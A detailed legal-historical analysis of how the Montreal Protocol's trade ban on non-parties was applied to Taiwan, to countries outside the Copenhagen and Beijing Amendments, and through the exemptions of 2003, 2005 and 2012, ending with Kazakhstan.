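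This would matter more once Taiwan joined GATT, which admits customs territories as well as states, because Taiwan could then complain of discrimination. Fletcher, the official who wrote the letter, believed the parties could defend themselves under GATT's health exception, as long as they treated Taiwan like other places with similar CFC policies.

Fletcher also argued that the reverse was true. If parties restricted trade with other GATT members that ignored the treaty's limits, they would have to restrict trade with Taiwan if it was equally lax. GATT's rule of equal treatment would then have restored much of the ban that option (a) removed, because the restrictions would depend on Taiwan's policy, regardless of its statehood. This was one official's legal opinion, and Taiwan was not yet a GATT member.

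His colleagues at the Foreign Office were less hopeful about keeping up the pressure. Hogwood, who handled the issue in its environment department, conceded that option (a) removed Britain's leverage. The speaking note proposed telling the Taiwanese informally that Britain's interpretation depended on their "good behaviour". But Britain could hardly claim that the treaty did not cover Taiwan while announcing that it would if Taiwan misbehaved. Officials recognised that they could not make the condition public and would find it hard to enforce.

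### Why nobody asked the Meeting of the Parties

Before settling on option (a), the British tried to involve the other parties. At the Copenhagen meeting in November 1992, where Colombia received its exemption, they discussed two ideas with European partners and other important delegations. Both were meant to get Taiwan to comply with the treaty and to let trade with it continue, without implying that it was a state.

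The first option was a formal decision under Article 11(4)(j), which lets the Meeting take any additional action needed to achieve the treaty's purposes. This would have avoided relying on Article 4(8), which refers to a "State". The second option was for the parties to reach an understanding, outside the formal meeting, on what Article 4 meant.

Taiwanese representatives then raised the issue in a public statement at Copenhagen. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, this ended any chance of persuading all the parties, including China, to agree for the foreseeable future. China might have been able to stay silent about a quiet arrangement, but it had to take a position on a public one.

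China could not have blocked a decision on its own, because Rule 40 of the rules of procedure required only a two-thirds majority, as Hogwood told colleagues on 12 January (*Montreal Protocol*, 1993). The parties could next take a decision at their yearly meeting in the autumn. Any party could also request an extraordinary meeting, which would go ahead if a third of the parties supported the request within six months.

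Hogwood nevertheless thought a vote unlikely. The Department of the Environment had called China's participation "the jewel in the crown", and she expected the parties to avoid anything that might lead China to withdraw. Several European governments had insisted at Copenhagen that any solution be acceptable to China. She concluded from the talks there that trade and political interests outweighed the environmental case for a formal decision, and that most parties would adopt the American reading.

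Hogwood wrote of a risk that China would leave the treaty but cited no Chinese threat to do so. The fear was still reasonable, because China was a huge country with growing demand for refrigerators, and losing it could have harmed the ozone layer far more than leaving Taiwan's status unsettled.

Taiwan was not among the 22 applicants that the Implementation Committee reviewed in August 1993. Only a "State not party" could apply, so accepting data from Taiwan would have implied recognizing it as a state, which most parties wanted to avoid.

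### The argument moves to Brussels

Option (a) also created a problem in European law. The Community's existing regulation on ozone-depleting chemicals, No 594/91, banned trade with "non-Parties", without the word "State". The European Commission, which proposed and administered Community law, considered Taiwan a non-party. If Britain allowed the trade, it might comply with the treaty but breach the regulation.

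Barrett suggested telling the Commission that the regulation was meant to implement the treaty and should therefore mean the same thing. The French texts did not differ in this way, so the missing word was probably an accident of English drafting. She also recommended pointing out the danger of a ban that could not be lifted.

The Commission was already drafting a replacement regulation, and the British hoped to have the word "State" added to it. Writing from the Far Eastern Department in *Montreal Protocol*, Davies (1993) said this would move Britain closer to the American position and "save a lot of angst". By then the member states had agreed on a common line on Taiwan, but he thought it "minimalist".

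Progress was slow. In the Department of the Environment's letter of 29 January 1993, *Montreal Protocol*, an official reported at least a dozen failed attempts to reach the Commission's environment directorate. The official also found that other governments generally did not understand what difference the missing word made.

The Commission's draft, which reached London by June 1993, mostly used the wording the British wanted. Barrett found "any State not party" in four of the five trade articles. The fifth, corresponding to Article 4(8), still referred to a "non-Party", and she proposed changing it. On 28 June the Foreign and Commonwealth Office asked for someone to raise the remaining inconsistencies with the Commission.

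The final text was the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3093/94* (1994). It used "State not Party" in all five articles, as the British had asked. But a new Article 13 extended the import and export bans on non-party states to any "territory not covered by the Protocol", so the British wording did not protect free trade as intended. Article 13 was probably added after Barrett's review, which had covered trade provisions ending at Article 12.

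Article 13 also allowed exemptions, which option (b) did not. The Commission could lift some or all of the bans if the territory's authorities fully complied with the treaty's limits and with Article 4, and had submitted Article 7 data. This test is almost the same as the one in Article 4(8), but it did not require a decision by a Meeting of the Parties. The Commission would consult a committee of member-state representatives, who voted by qualified majority. If the Commission went against the committee's opinion, the Council could overrule it.

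Article 12 of the regulation kept the treaty's procedure for non-party states, letting the Commission authorise trade with them only after a Meeting of the Parties had found them compliant. China sat in the Meeting but not in the Commission's committee, so the Community could decide on Taiwan without confronting China in a vote.

Legally, the arrangement still seems to depend on option (a). If Taiwan was a "State not party" under the treaty, the Community could not lift the ban without a determination by the Meeting. If the treaty did not cover Taiwan, the Community could ban or permit the trade, and could require Taiwan to comply before allowing it. The arrangement also dealt with the loss of leverage better than the informal warning British officials had considered, because the condition was public and written into law.

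### The Commission lifts the ban in 2006

The European Commission used this power under Regulation No 2037/2000, which had replaced the 1994 regulation. Its *Commission Decision of 6 March 2006* exempted the "separate customs territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", the name under which Taiwan had joined the WTO in 2002. The decision lifted the bans on importing the chemicals, and products containing them, from Taiwan and the corresponding bans on exports.

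The Commission reasoned that Taiwan was an important trading partner with which the Community should encourage trade and investment. It also said that Taiwan was in full compliance and had sent Article 7 data to the Ozone Secretariat, although it had joined neither the Protocol nor its parent convention. Taiwan had therefore done what a non-party seeking an exemption under Article 4(8) must do, but a regional authority had made the finding instead of the Meeting of the Parties.

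The decision gives no figures and no account of how the Commission checked them. It also sets no end date and requires no new data, so on its face it was more generous than the exemptions the Meeting had given Poland and Turkey.

The Community's ban had applied to Taiwan for more than eleven years, unless the Commission had acted earlier under the 1994 regulation. The ban may have mattered little for CFCs, which Taiwan had officially stopped consuming in 1996. HCFCs probably prompted the decision, because Taiwan still used them and the treaty's ban on trading them with non-parties had begun in 2004.

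European law still treats territories separately from states. The European Parliament and Council's current *Regulation (EU) 2024/590* (2024) includes both states and "territories not covered by the Protocol" in the heading of its article on trade with outsiders.

### Taiwan's own phase-out

Taiwan had started to follow the treaty before anyone settled its status. Its government set up a working group of several ministries in 1989, and the industry ministry issued rules on the listed chemicals in 1993. *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2024), which uses official Taiwanese data, reports that consumption of halons has been zero since 1994 and that of CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform since 1996. These are the treaty's dates for developed countries, which are earlier than those for developing countries.

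The study's conclusion is less precise, dating the end of these chemicals only to "prior to 2010". Its consumption figures come from Taiwan's environment ministry and customs statistics, so they are the government's own. Most parties' figures are too, but parties have to answer to the Implementation Committee for missing data.

For HCFCs, Taiwan set a baseline of 638.156 tonnes, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, and then lowered its limit in steps.

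| From 1 January | Share of baseline | Limit in weighted tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 65% | 414.801 |
| 2010 | 25% | 159.539 |
| 2015 | 10% | 63.816 |
| 2020 | 0.5% | 3.191 |
| 2030 | 0% | 0 |

The percentages and dates are again those for developed countries, but the baseline may not be. Under the treaty, a developed country's baseline is calculated from its 1989 consumption of HCFCs and CFCs. According to the study, Taiwan's was based on its 1996 consumption. If that is right, Taiwan applied the treaty's timetable to a different baseline, which could have made every step easier or harder to meet.

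The remaining allowance is only 3.191 tonnes, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. That equals about 58 actual tonnes of HCFC-22, a common refrigerant with an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055. Taiwan permits this only for servicing existing refrigerators and air conditioners.

Taiwan also stopped making HCFCs. Its only producer stopped making HCFC-141b and HCFC-142b when the treaty's production freeze began in 2004. It made 80 weighted tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2005, or roughly 1,450 actual tonnes. The study gives both June 2005 and 2006 as the end of all production. Either way, production had ended or was about to end when the Commission lifted the European ban.

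There is also some evidence that Taiwan banned trade with other non-parties, as the exemption requires. Its 2004 rules on methyl bromide restrict imports to countries and regions that follow the Protocol's requirements and have been approved by the Taiwanese authorities. The same rules limit the chemical to quarantine, pre-shipment treatment and academic research.

Taiwan justifies its import ban on controlled chemicals to other governments under trade law. The WTO's *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* (2020), a record of Taiwan's notification, cites the health exception in GATT Article XX(b) and leaves the entry for commitments outside the WTO blank. A party to the Montreal Protocol could have listed the treaty there, but Taiwan follows it without being bound by it.

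Taiwan has kept in contact with the treaty's institutions in other ways. Two environment officials and a foreign ministry secretary travelled to Quito for the 2018 Meeting of the Parties, according to their trip report, *出席「蒙特婁議定書第三十次締約國會議」報告* (謝, 謝 and 朱, 2018).

### HFCs and the ban due in 2033

Taiwan's emissions of HFCs, which warm the climate, fell from the equivalent of 2.33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2001 to 373,000 tonnes in 2011. Ending HCFC-22 production helped, because making HCFC-22 releases HFC-23 as a by-product. Emissions then rose to 1.555 million tonnes in 2022 as industry used more HFCs in place of the older chemicals.

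In November 2023 the environment ministry published draft rules to limit 18 HFCs and their mixtures. The draft proposed a baseline equivalent to about 24.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, a freeze on consumption from 2024 and an 80 per cent cut by 2045. The ministry announced two sets of HFC regulations on 25 February 2025 (Taiwan Today, *MOENV announces new regulations on HFCs*, 2025).

This time the draft did not follow the developed countries' timetable. The table compares the draft's limits with those of the Kigali Amendment, as percentages of each baseline.

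| Year | Taiwan's draft | Developed countries (Article 2J) | Most developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 2029 | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| 2035 | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| 2040 | 50% | 15% | 50% |
| 2045 | 20% | 15% | 20% |

The baselines use different years, so the percentages are not exactly comparable, but the match with the developing-country schedule is too close to be a coincidence. The choice of schedule could matter in 2033, when Kigali's ban on trading HFCs with non-parties begins. The exemption requires compliance with Article 2J and does not include the later deadlines for developing-country parties. If Taiwan keeps to the draft's schedule, its 2033 limit will be 90 per cent of its baseline, compared with 30 per cent for a developed country.

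Under option (a), this gap has no legal effect because the ban does not apply to Taiwan, so Taiwan needs no exemption. But a government that treats Taiwan as a non-party and applies the test in Article 4(8) word for word would have to refuse it the exemption. Taiwan's HCFC limits do not create this problem because they follow the same steps as those for developed countries.

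## The twenty requests of 2003 and the redefinition of a non-party

Taiwan's case depended on whether it counted as a "State not party to this Protocol". In 2003 the meaning of that phrase became a problem for most of the treaty's own members. The Beijing Amendment required the countries that had joined it to stop trading HCFCs with any "State not party" from 1 January 2004. Article 4(9) treats a country as a non-party for a chemical if it has not accepted "the control measures in effect" for that chemical. The Copenhagen Amendment limited the consumption of HCFCs and the Beijing Amendment limited their production, and nobody had settled whether a country had to accept one or both to count as a party for HCFCs.

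In November 2003 the Protocol had 184 parties, of which 154 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment and 57 the Beijing Amendment, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 November 2003* (2003). That made 30 of them non-parties for HCFCs if only the Copenhagen Amendment was required, or 127 if both amendments were.

Many of those countries depended on HCFCs to replace CFCs. At a working-group meeting in Montreal in July 2003 (UNEP, 2003), the treaty's technical panel forecast that developing countries' demand for the refrigerant HCFC-22 would triple from its 2002 level. One participant feared a shortage as early as 2005, particularly in developing countries that had already carried out conversion projects. A trade ban would have made any shortage worse for countries that had switched from CFCs to HCFCs.

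The panel's representative told the meeting, as if the matter were settled, that all countries needed to have ratified the Copenhagen Amendment and that countries producing HCFCs also needed to have ratified the Beijing Amendment. Japan put its disagreement on the record. The United States then chaired a contact group, an informal negotiating group open to interested countries. On 10 July, the group reported four readings of Article 4(9).

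### Four readings of one sentence

Under all four readings, a developed country that had joined neither amendment counted as a non-party. The dispute was mainly about countries that had joined Copenhagen but not Beijing. The table shows the status of these countries under each reading, and who supported that reading. Over the summer, nine parties sent written comments, which the Secretariat attached to UNEP's *Informations communiquées par les Parties sur les incidences de l'entrée en vigueur* (2003).

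| Amendment that counts | Country that makes no HCFCs | Country that makes HCFCs | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen alone | may trade | may trade | Brazil, Japan, South Korea |
| Both | may not trade | may not trade | European Community |
| Both for producers, Copenhagen for the rest | may trade | may not trade | United States |
| Copenhagen for imports, Beijing for a producer's exports | may import | may import but not export | Argentina |

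South Korea argued that the Copenhagen Amendment's limit on consumption already covered production, because the treaty uses production to calculate consumption. This is only partly right, because a country that makes 1,000 tonnes and exports 900 has a consumption of only 100 tonnes. The Copenhagen limit therefore does not stop it from making more for export, whereas the Beijing Amendment's limit on production does. Japan reasoned that a country bound by either amendment had agreed to control measures on HCFCs. That is true, but Article 4(9) refers to *the* control measures in effect, which more naturally means all of them.

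The European Community relied on the same wording, and pointed out that nothing in Article 4 distinguishes countries that produce HCFCs from those that do not. It also described a loophole in the other three readings. Under them, a country that has joined both amendments could sell HCFCs to one that has joined only Copenhagen. The buyer, which is not bound by Beijing's trade ban, could then resell them to a country that has joined neither. The Community did not think its own reading was too harsh, since a country shut out by it could still ask for an exemption under Article 4(8).

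The United States called its approach pragmatic. A country that makes no HCFCs has no production to limit, so in practice it is in the same position as a producer that has accepted the Beijing Amendment's limits. However, such a country could later build a factory without having accepted those limits. Sri Lanka, which liked both the American and the Argentine readings, wanted continuous monitoring for new plants if the parties adopted either.

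Argentina argued, on grounds of fairness and incentives, that a country that had joined the Copenhagen Amendment would have gained nothing by joining if it faced the same ban as a country that had joined neither Copenhagen nor Beijing. Argentina, Brazil and South Korea had not joined the Beijing Amendment at the time, and each supported a reading that would spare it some or all of the ban.

Argentina also made an argument that applied to all four readings. Developing countries had no limits on HCFCs until 2016 under either amendment, so it made little difference whether a country had agreed to control measures that were not yet in effect for it. The parties eventually based their compromise on this argument.

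### The twenty requests

The contact group had suggested that governments not party to the Beijing Amendment think about what data they might need for an Article 4(8) request, in case the parties could not agree in time. On 26 August the Secretariat wrote to all parties about the clause and asked those that wanted to use it to send information on their compliance by 28 September.

UNEP reported in the Secretariat's note on the requests that twenty countries had asked for the exemption by 27 October. Another six, including Brazil and Turkey, replied that they were ratifying the Beijing Amendment. The twenty included Colombia, the first country to receive the exemption in 1992, as well as Nicaragua and Sudan, whose data the Implementation Committee had accepted in 1993.

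At least fifteen of the twenty had joined the Copenhagen Amendment, so under the most lenient reading they needed no exemption. They requested one in case a stricter reading prevailed. The Secretariat warned that countries outside either amendment could face restrictions whatever the parties decided.

The Secretariat checked each applicant's data reports for 1986 to 2002 and its compliance with the limits in 2002. The Arabic edition of its note, UNEP's *الأطراف التي تقدمت بطلب للاستفادة من الفقرة 8 من المادة 4* (2003), preserves the tick marks showing the results. All twenty applicants met the data reporting requirement, but only thirteen complied with the limits.

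| Applicants | Developing country under Article 5 | Possible breach in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Benin, Bolivia, Cambodia, Colombia, Georgia, Indonesia, Peru, Sudan | yes | none |
| Cameroon | yes | halons and methyl bromide above baseline |
| Mexico | yes | halons above baseline |
| Morocco | yes | HBFCs not phased out |
| Nicaragua, Papua New Guinea, Thailand | yes | methyl bromide above baseline |
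| Australia, Belarus, Greece, Kazakhstan | no | none |
| Russia | no | 46.14 weighted tonnes of methyl bromide, against a baseline of zero |

None of the possible breaches involved HCFCs. But Article 4(8) requires compliance with the limits on every chemical, so a country that wanted HCFCs for its refrigerators could fail to qualify because its farmers used too much fumigant.

The Secretariat added that methyl bromide was "not controlled yet" for Papua New Guinea and Russia, because neither had joined the Copenhagen Amendment. Not having joined would be a good defence against a charge of breaking the treaty, but it does not help a country qualify for an exemption, because Article 4(8) requires non-parties to meet limits they have never accepted.

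For developing countries, however, the Secretariat seems to have applied a milder test than the developed countries' timetable, which a literal reading of the clause would require. It flagged Mexico only for exceeding its halon baseline, not for using halons at all. The United States had asked in its comments whether "full compliance" meant compliance by Article 5 standards. The Secretariat evidently assumed that it did, at least for countries that were already parties to the Protocol.

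The Secretariat did not assess whether applicants enforced their own trade bans, which was the other part of the test. This could have been a problem because, according to Sri Lanka, most developing countries had no national rules on trade with non-parties.

### How the parties avoided a ruling

In late October, the American coordinator of the contact group circulated a compromise, UNEP's *Proposal by the Coordinator of the Contact Group* (2003). It warned that without an agreement, each party to the Beijing Amendment would decide for itself which countries were non-parties, and that this could unsettle the HCFC market and lead to legal disputes.

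The coordinator proposed to treat developing countries as parties until 2016 and to use Article 4(8) for the roughly 25 developed countries that had not joined the Beijing Amendment. The proposal cited the provisional exemptions of 1992 as a precedent. The European Community had also recommended them as a point of reference, although the parties had stopped allowing such exemptions in 1993.

The coordinator also had several fallback options in case the parties could not agree on a reading for developed countries. One was to ask only those that had not joined the Copenhagen Amendment for certificates of compliance, and to postpone the question of the Beijing Amendment for a year or two. Another was to let each country choose a reading and certify that it complied with it.

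Thirty-three countries took part in the contact group in Nairobi on 8 November, two days before the yearly meeting opened. They agreed on a text, which the parties adopted on 14 November as UNEP's *Decision XV/3*.

First, the parties decided that developing countries would not count as non-parties for HCFCs until 1 January 2016, whether or not they had joined either amendment. This resolved fifteen of the twenty requests, including six of the seven with possible breaches. Decision XX/9 later moved the 2016 date to 2013.

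For all other countries, the parties adopted the European Community's strict reading, under which a developed country that had not joined both amendments counted as a non-party. The coordinator had predicted that agreement on the developed countries would be easier once the developing countries' status was settled. Argentina, Brazil and South Korea, all Article 5 parties, no longer had a reason to resist the strict reading, at least until 2016.

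The parties then gave developed countries a way to postpone the ban. A country had until 31 March 2004 to notify the Secretariat that it intended to ratify the Beijing Amendment as soon as possible, certify that it fully complied with Articles 2, 2A to 2G and 4 as amended at Copenhagen, and submit supporting data. It would count as a party until the end of the parties' 2005 meeting, provided it updated its data by 31 March 2005.

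The deadline fell three months after the ban began, and the decision does not explicitly cover the period in between. In February 2004, for example, a company in a country that had joined the Beijing Amendment could not be sure whether it was allowed to ship HCFCs to a developed country that had not yet filed its papers.

The Secretariat was to pass the papers to the Implementation Committee and the parties, who would consider at their 2004 meeting how the decision was working. The decision mentions none of the twenty applicants, and the parties neither granted nor refused their requests.

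### An interpretation or an exemption

The parties presented all of this as an interpretation. In the preamble, they acknowledged that "State not party" could have different meanings for HCFCs and said they were establishing "a single interpretation" by consensus. They quoted Article 4(8) but did not claim to be using it.

The description is fair for developing countries. The coordinator pointed out that Article 4(9) refers to control measures "in effect", not "in force". A limit can be legally in force before it applies to a particular group of countries. The coordinator added that this reading would barely weaken the bans on other chemicals, since by 2003 nearly all of them had limits in effect for developing countries too.

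The text does not fit this reading perfectly. Article 4(9) refers to measures in effect "for that substance", and HCFCs were already subject to limits in developed countries. The reading also let in countries that had not accepted any limit on HCFCs. Cambodia had ratified none of the amendments when it asked for the exemption, yet it could now trade HCFCs as if it were a party. Still, the sentence was ambiguous, and this was a reasonable way to resolve it.

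The concession to developed countries is much harder to defend as an interpretation, and was in substance a temporary exemption. Whether a country has agreed to be bound by a limit depends on what it has ratified. Announcing that it intends to ratify does not change that, and the meaning of "State not party" cannot depend on whether a country updates its data the following March. The parties justified the concession by the "practical difficulties" of the timing, which are a good reason to spare a country from a ban but are not evidence of what Article 4(9) means.

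This exemption was easier to obtain than one under Article 4(8), because a country stopped counting as a non-party once it filed its papers, without the Meeting having to find that it complied. The test was also weaker. Article 4(8) then required compliance with Articles 2A to 2I, but the certificate covered only 2A to 2G. It therefore left out Article 2H on methyl bromide, the only chemical for which the Secretariat had flagged Russia, and the limit on HCFC production, which was not in the Copenhagen version of the treaty. A developed country could therefore keep trading HCFCs without capping their production, although that cap was the reason for requiring it to join the Beijing Amendment.

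Article 4(8) does not require a country to say that it will ratify, but the concession did, so a developed country that kept to every limit but did not intend to ratify the Beijing Amendment could not use it. The parties had favoured countries about to ratify since 1993, and now they made a stated intention to ratify an explicit condition.

Under Article 4(8), the Meeting would have had to find each applicant "in full compliance" or turn it down, and the Secretariat had just reported possible breaches by seven of them. By calling the arrangement an interpretation of the term "non-party", the parties avoided both embarrassing those seven and certifying that they complied. This was probably part of the decision's appeal, though the parties did not give it as a reason.

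### Eight countries file and nine do not

The Implementation Committee reviewed the papers in Geneva in July 2004. Its findings are in UNEP's *Comments by the Implementation Committee on information received by the Secretariat* (2004), which lists seventeen developed countries that had not joined the Beijing Amendment by early April. The coordinator had counted about 25 the previous October, so several had probably ratified in the meantime. The approaching ban may have led them to ratify sooner, although some, such as the Czech Republic, had already begun ratifying.

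Eight of the seventeen had filed everything on time: Australia, Greece, Italy, Kazakhstan, Poland, Portugal, Russia and Ukraine. In the Committee's cautious wording, they "would therefore appear to fall outside" the definition of a non-party until the 2005 meeting. Russia and Kazakhstan qualified even though UNEP listed both as outside the Copenhagen Amendment too. (The Secretariat's 2003 note had given a ratification date for Kazakhstan, apparently by mistake.)

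The other nine had not filed: Austria, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Belgium, Ireland, Latvia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. They appeared to be outsiders for HCFCs.

The published results show only whether each country had submitted the required items, with no consumption figures or assessment of whether the certificates were true. As in 1993, a country's status depended on its paperwork, and the result could be far from a judgement of compliance. Belarus and Russia had both requested the exemption in 2003, and the Secretariat had found no breach by Belarus and a possible one by Russia. But Russia filed again under the new rules and Belarus did not, so Russia was treated as a party for trade purposes and Belarus as a non-party.

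### Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Latvia

Four of the nine countries that had not filed belonged to the European Community by the time the Committee met. The Community had joined the Beijing Amendment on 25 March 2004, six days before the deadline. The Committee could not decide whether this covered the Community's members, so it set out three scenarios for the parties.

Whether Austria, Belgium and Ireland were parties or non-parties depended on whether the Community had the power to ratify on behalf of its members. If it did, they did not need to file requests. Latvia had to be considered separately because it joined the Community only in May 2004, after the deadline.

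The decision's wording slightly favours treating the members as non-parties. It refers separately to "States and regional economic integration organizations" that have not agreed to be bound, which suggests that a state must give its own consent. But it would have been strange for Germany, which had joined the Beijing Amendment, to have to stop selling HCFCs to Austria, a fellow member of the single market. The Community's own regulation on ozone-depleting chemicals already applied in Austria, regardless of whether it had ratified the amendment.

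Greece, Italy and Portugal avoided the problem by filing their own papers, as did Poland, which joined the Community at the same time as Latvia. The Community was partly responsible for the problem, because it had argued for the strictest of the four readings on behalf of all fifteen members and the ten countries about to join, including the four whose status was now in doubt.

### What the ban meant for those left out

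The Community's ratification could not help Azerbaijan, Belarus, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan or Uzbekistan. The decision automatically barred every party to the Beijing Amendment from trading HCFCs with them. American companies, for example, could trade HCFCs with any developing country, but only with developed countries that had joined both amendments or followed the notification procedure.

They could still have obtained HCFCs lawfully elsewhere, because the ban bound only parties to the Beijing Amendment. Countries that had filed their papers, such as Russia, could buy HCFCs from those parties and were free to resell them, because the certificate required compliance with Article 4 as amended at Copenhagen, which did not restrict HCFC trade. A German company could therefore sell HCFCs to Russia, and a Russian company could resell them to Belarus.

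This was the loophole the Community had warned about the year before. The parties had addressed it only in the preamble, where they said they expected members of the Beijing Amendment to trade in ways that did not result in HCFCs reaching outsiders. They recognised a "need to assess" whether this happened, but set up no procedure for it. The decision may therefore have changed the route by which HCFCs reached the five countries more than the amount, though the Committee's comments include no trade figures that could show whether it did.

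The Committee suggested that countries which had missed the deadline apply for an exemption under Article 4(8) at the parties' meeting in Prague in November 2004. The next exemptions under the clause came only in 2005, so the Prague meeting seems to have left these countries' status unchanged.

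## The one-year exemptions of 2005 and 2012

The parties' 2003 concession to developed countries expired on the last day of their December 2005 meeting. Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan had told the Secretariat that they were ratifying the Beijing Amendment, but none had finished. Unless the parties acted, every party to the amendment would have to stop trading HCFCs with the four countries the next day.

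In 2005 the parties used Article 4(8) itself for the first time since 1994, when they had applied it to Poland and Turkey. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/3* exempted Belgium, Poland and Portugal starting on 17 December 2005. *Decision XVII/4* covers Tajikistan in the same terms.

### How the 2005 exemptions worked

In both decisions the parties acknowledged that ratification was under way and expressed regret that the countries would miss the deadline "despite their best efforts". Based on the countries' reported data and a review by the Implementation Committee, the parties found that all four fully complied with Articles 2, 2A to 2I and 4, including the Beijing Amendment. The finding and the exemption would expire at the end of the next yearly meeting, in 2006.

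The parties had never followed the treaty's procedure so closely. They named the countries, the Committee had reviewed the data, and the Meeting made an explicit finding before the exemption began. The test was also stricter than the one for the 2003 certificate, because the four countries had to comply with the limits of the amendment they had not yet joined.

The parties added the one-year limit themselves. It kept the finding of compliance up to date and required a government whose parliament kept delaying to ask again.

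Belgium's exemption suggests that the European Community's ratification did not cover the Community's members, a question the Committee had been unable to decide in 2004. If the ratification had covered them, Belgium, Poland and Portugal would have needed no exemption.

Belgium and Tajikistan both missed the March 2004 deadline for the concession, yet the 2005 decisions describe them as having notified the Secretariat under it. The parties seem to have accepted late notices. Otherwise, Tajikistan had counted as a non-party for HCFCs since 2004, and its exemption legalized trade that had been illegal for almost two years.

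The Ozone Secretariat's list of decisions, *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol*, includes no renewal for any of the four countries. Any of them that had still not ratified when the 2006 meeting ended was therefore treated as a non-party again.

### The developing countries' date moves to 2013

Developing countries did not face this problem in 2005, because the parties had agreed not to treat them as non-parties for HCFCs until 2016, when their HCFC limits would begin. In 2007, the parties agreed to phase out HCFCs faster and moved the start of those limits to 1 January 2013.

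A year later, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XX/9* changed the trade date to match, replacing the paragraph that contained the 2016 date with the same paragraph dated 2013. This followed from the parties' reasoning in 2003, which had tied the trade date to the start of the limits.

A government that had put off ratifying the Beijing Amendment thus had three fewer years to ratify it, though it got more than four years' warning. As the new date approached, Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua notified the Secretariat that their ratifications were still under way.

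### The seven exemptions of 2012

The parties exempted all seven through the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/2*, adopted at the last yearly meeting before the ban. The exemptions began on 1 January 2013 and were to expire at the end of the next meeting. That meeting closed in Bangkok on 25 October 2013, according to UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2013), so the exemptions lasted less than ten months.

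The 2012 decision follows the form of the 2005 one, except that the parties acknowledged that the Committee had "not specifically considered" six of the seven states under Article 4(8). They relied instead on the Committee's general report to the meeting, which indicated that the six complied.

There was some justification for this. The treaty requires data and a finding by the Meeting, and does not mention the Committee. All seven countries had already joined the Protocol and had to report to the Secretariat every year, so the Committee's routine review covered much of what the Meeting had to decide. That review was probably weakest on whether the countries enforced their own trade bans, but Haiti or Chad is unlikely to have been selling HCFCs to outsiders.

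The timing of the exemptions is harder to defend, because the limit on HCFCs took effect for these countries on the same day, so their data could not show whether they would comply with it. Colombia's 1992 exemption had the same weakness but no end date, whereas the later exemptions expired before the countries had a full year of data under the new limit.

The finding and the exemption both name Nicaragua, but the passage about the Committee and the parties' expression of regret do not. If the Committee reviewed Nicaragua separately, that would explain the first omission but not the second. Nicaragua may instead have been added to the draft late. Either way, the exemption was valid because the operative paragraphs include Nicaragua.

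The seven exemptions are also the best evidence on whether a developing country outside an amendment has to meet the rich countries' timetable. That timetable would have required each of the seven to cut its HCFC consumption to 25 per cent of its baseline by 2010, while the developing countries' timetable set no HCFC limit until 2013. All seven are very unlikely to have cut their consumption by three quarters without having to, and the Committee had no reason to check whether they had, so the parties must have applied the later deadlines.

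### A declaration or a yearly request

Decision XXIV/2 also let developing countries that were outside the Beijing Amendment but not among the seven use the procedure that developed countries had used in 2004. A country that declared its intention to ratify and filed a certificate and data by 31 March 2013 would fall outside the definition of a "State not party" until the end of the 2013 meeting.

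The declaration protected a country for as long as a formal exemption did, but without a finding by the Meeting. As in 2003, the parties presented it as a matter of definition.

The parties tightened the certificate to cover Articles 2A to 2I; the 2003 version had stopped at 2G. The Secretariat also had to post each country's papers on its website within a week, so an exporter could check whether a customer had filed.

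Two faults remained from 2003. The ban again began three months before the deadline, and the decision does not explain how to treat a country that intended to file but had not yet filed. The certificate also refers to the treaty "as amended by the Copenhagen Amendment", so a country could probably still truthfully certify compliance while reselling HCFCs to an outsider. That wording is also clumsy, because the certificate cites Article 2I, which did not exist until the Beijing Amendment.

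Developed countries could not use the declaration. The parties stated that every other state outside the Beijing Amendment was a "State not party", with no grace period.

The decision created the first standing procedure for using the clause, which applies to the years after 2013. A country that is not a party to the Beijing Amendment sends a request to the Secretariat before the Implementation Committee's last meeting ahead of the yearly Meeting of the Parties. The Secretariat informs the Committee, which reviews the country's data and drafts a recommendation. The parties then consider the request. A country that wants the exemption for another year has to ask again.

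This procedure is open to both developed and developing countries and does not require a promise to ratify, so a government could apply every year and keep to the limits indefinitely without joining the amendment. That makes it closer to the clause as written in 1987 than anything the parties had done since Colombia's case. But by the time it was introduced, hardly any countries were left that could use it. The Secretariat's list of decisions on compliant non-parties ends with Decision XXIV/2, so no country seems to have obtained an exemption this way.

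### Kazakhstan, an outsider for almost nine years

Kazakhstan had asked for an exemption in 2003 and filed its papers in 2004, so the parties treated it as a party until December 2005. It was not among the four countries exempted that month. It joined the Beijing Amendment only on 19 September 2014, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/13*. The treaty classifies Kazakhstan as a developed country, so the grace period for developing countries did not apply to it.

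In 2010 the parties noted with concern that Kazakhstan was the only developed-country party that had not ratified even the Copenhagen Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/17* states that this "prevents Kazakhstan from trading" in ozone-depleting substances, particularly HCFCs, with parties, and urges it to ratify.

The trade had not stopped. South Korea reported exporting 37 tonnes of HCFCs in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009 to a developed country outside the Copenhagen Amendment, and the parties found it in breach of the trade ban (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXII/16*). In 2011 they made the same finding about Russia, which had exported 70.2 tonnes in 2009 (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXIII/27*), and about the European Union, which had exported 16.616 tonnes that year (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXIII/26*).

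None of these decisions names the buyer, but it was almost certainly Kazakhstan, the only country that still fitted the description in 2010. If so, Kazakhstan bought about 105 tonnes from the three exporters in 2009, while the ban applied to it.

The exporters had reported these sales themselves. After publicly finding them in breach, the parties took no further action, because all three had tightened their controls or promised to.

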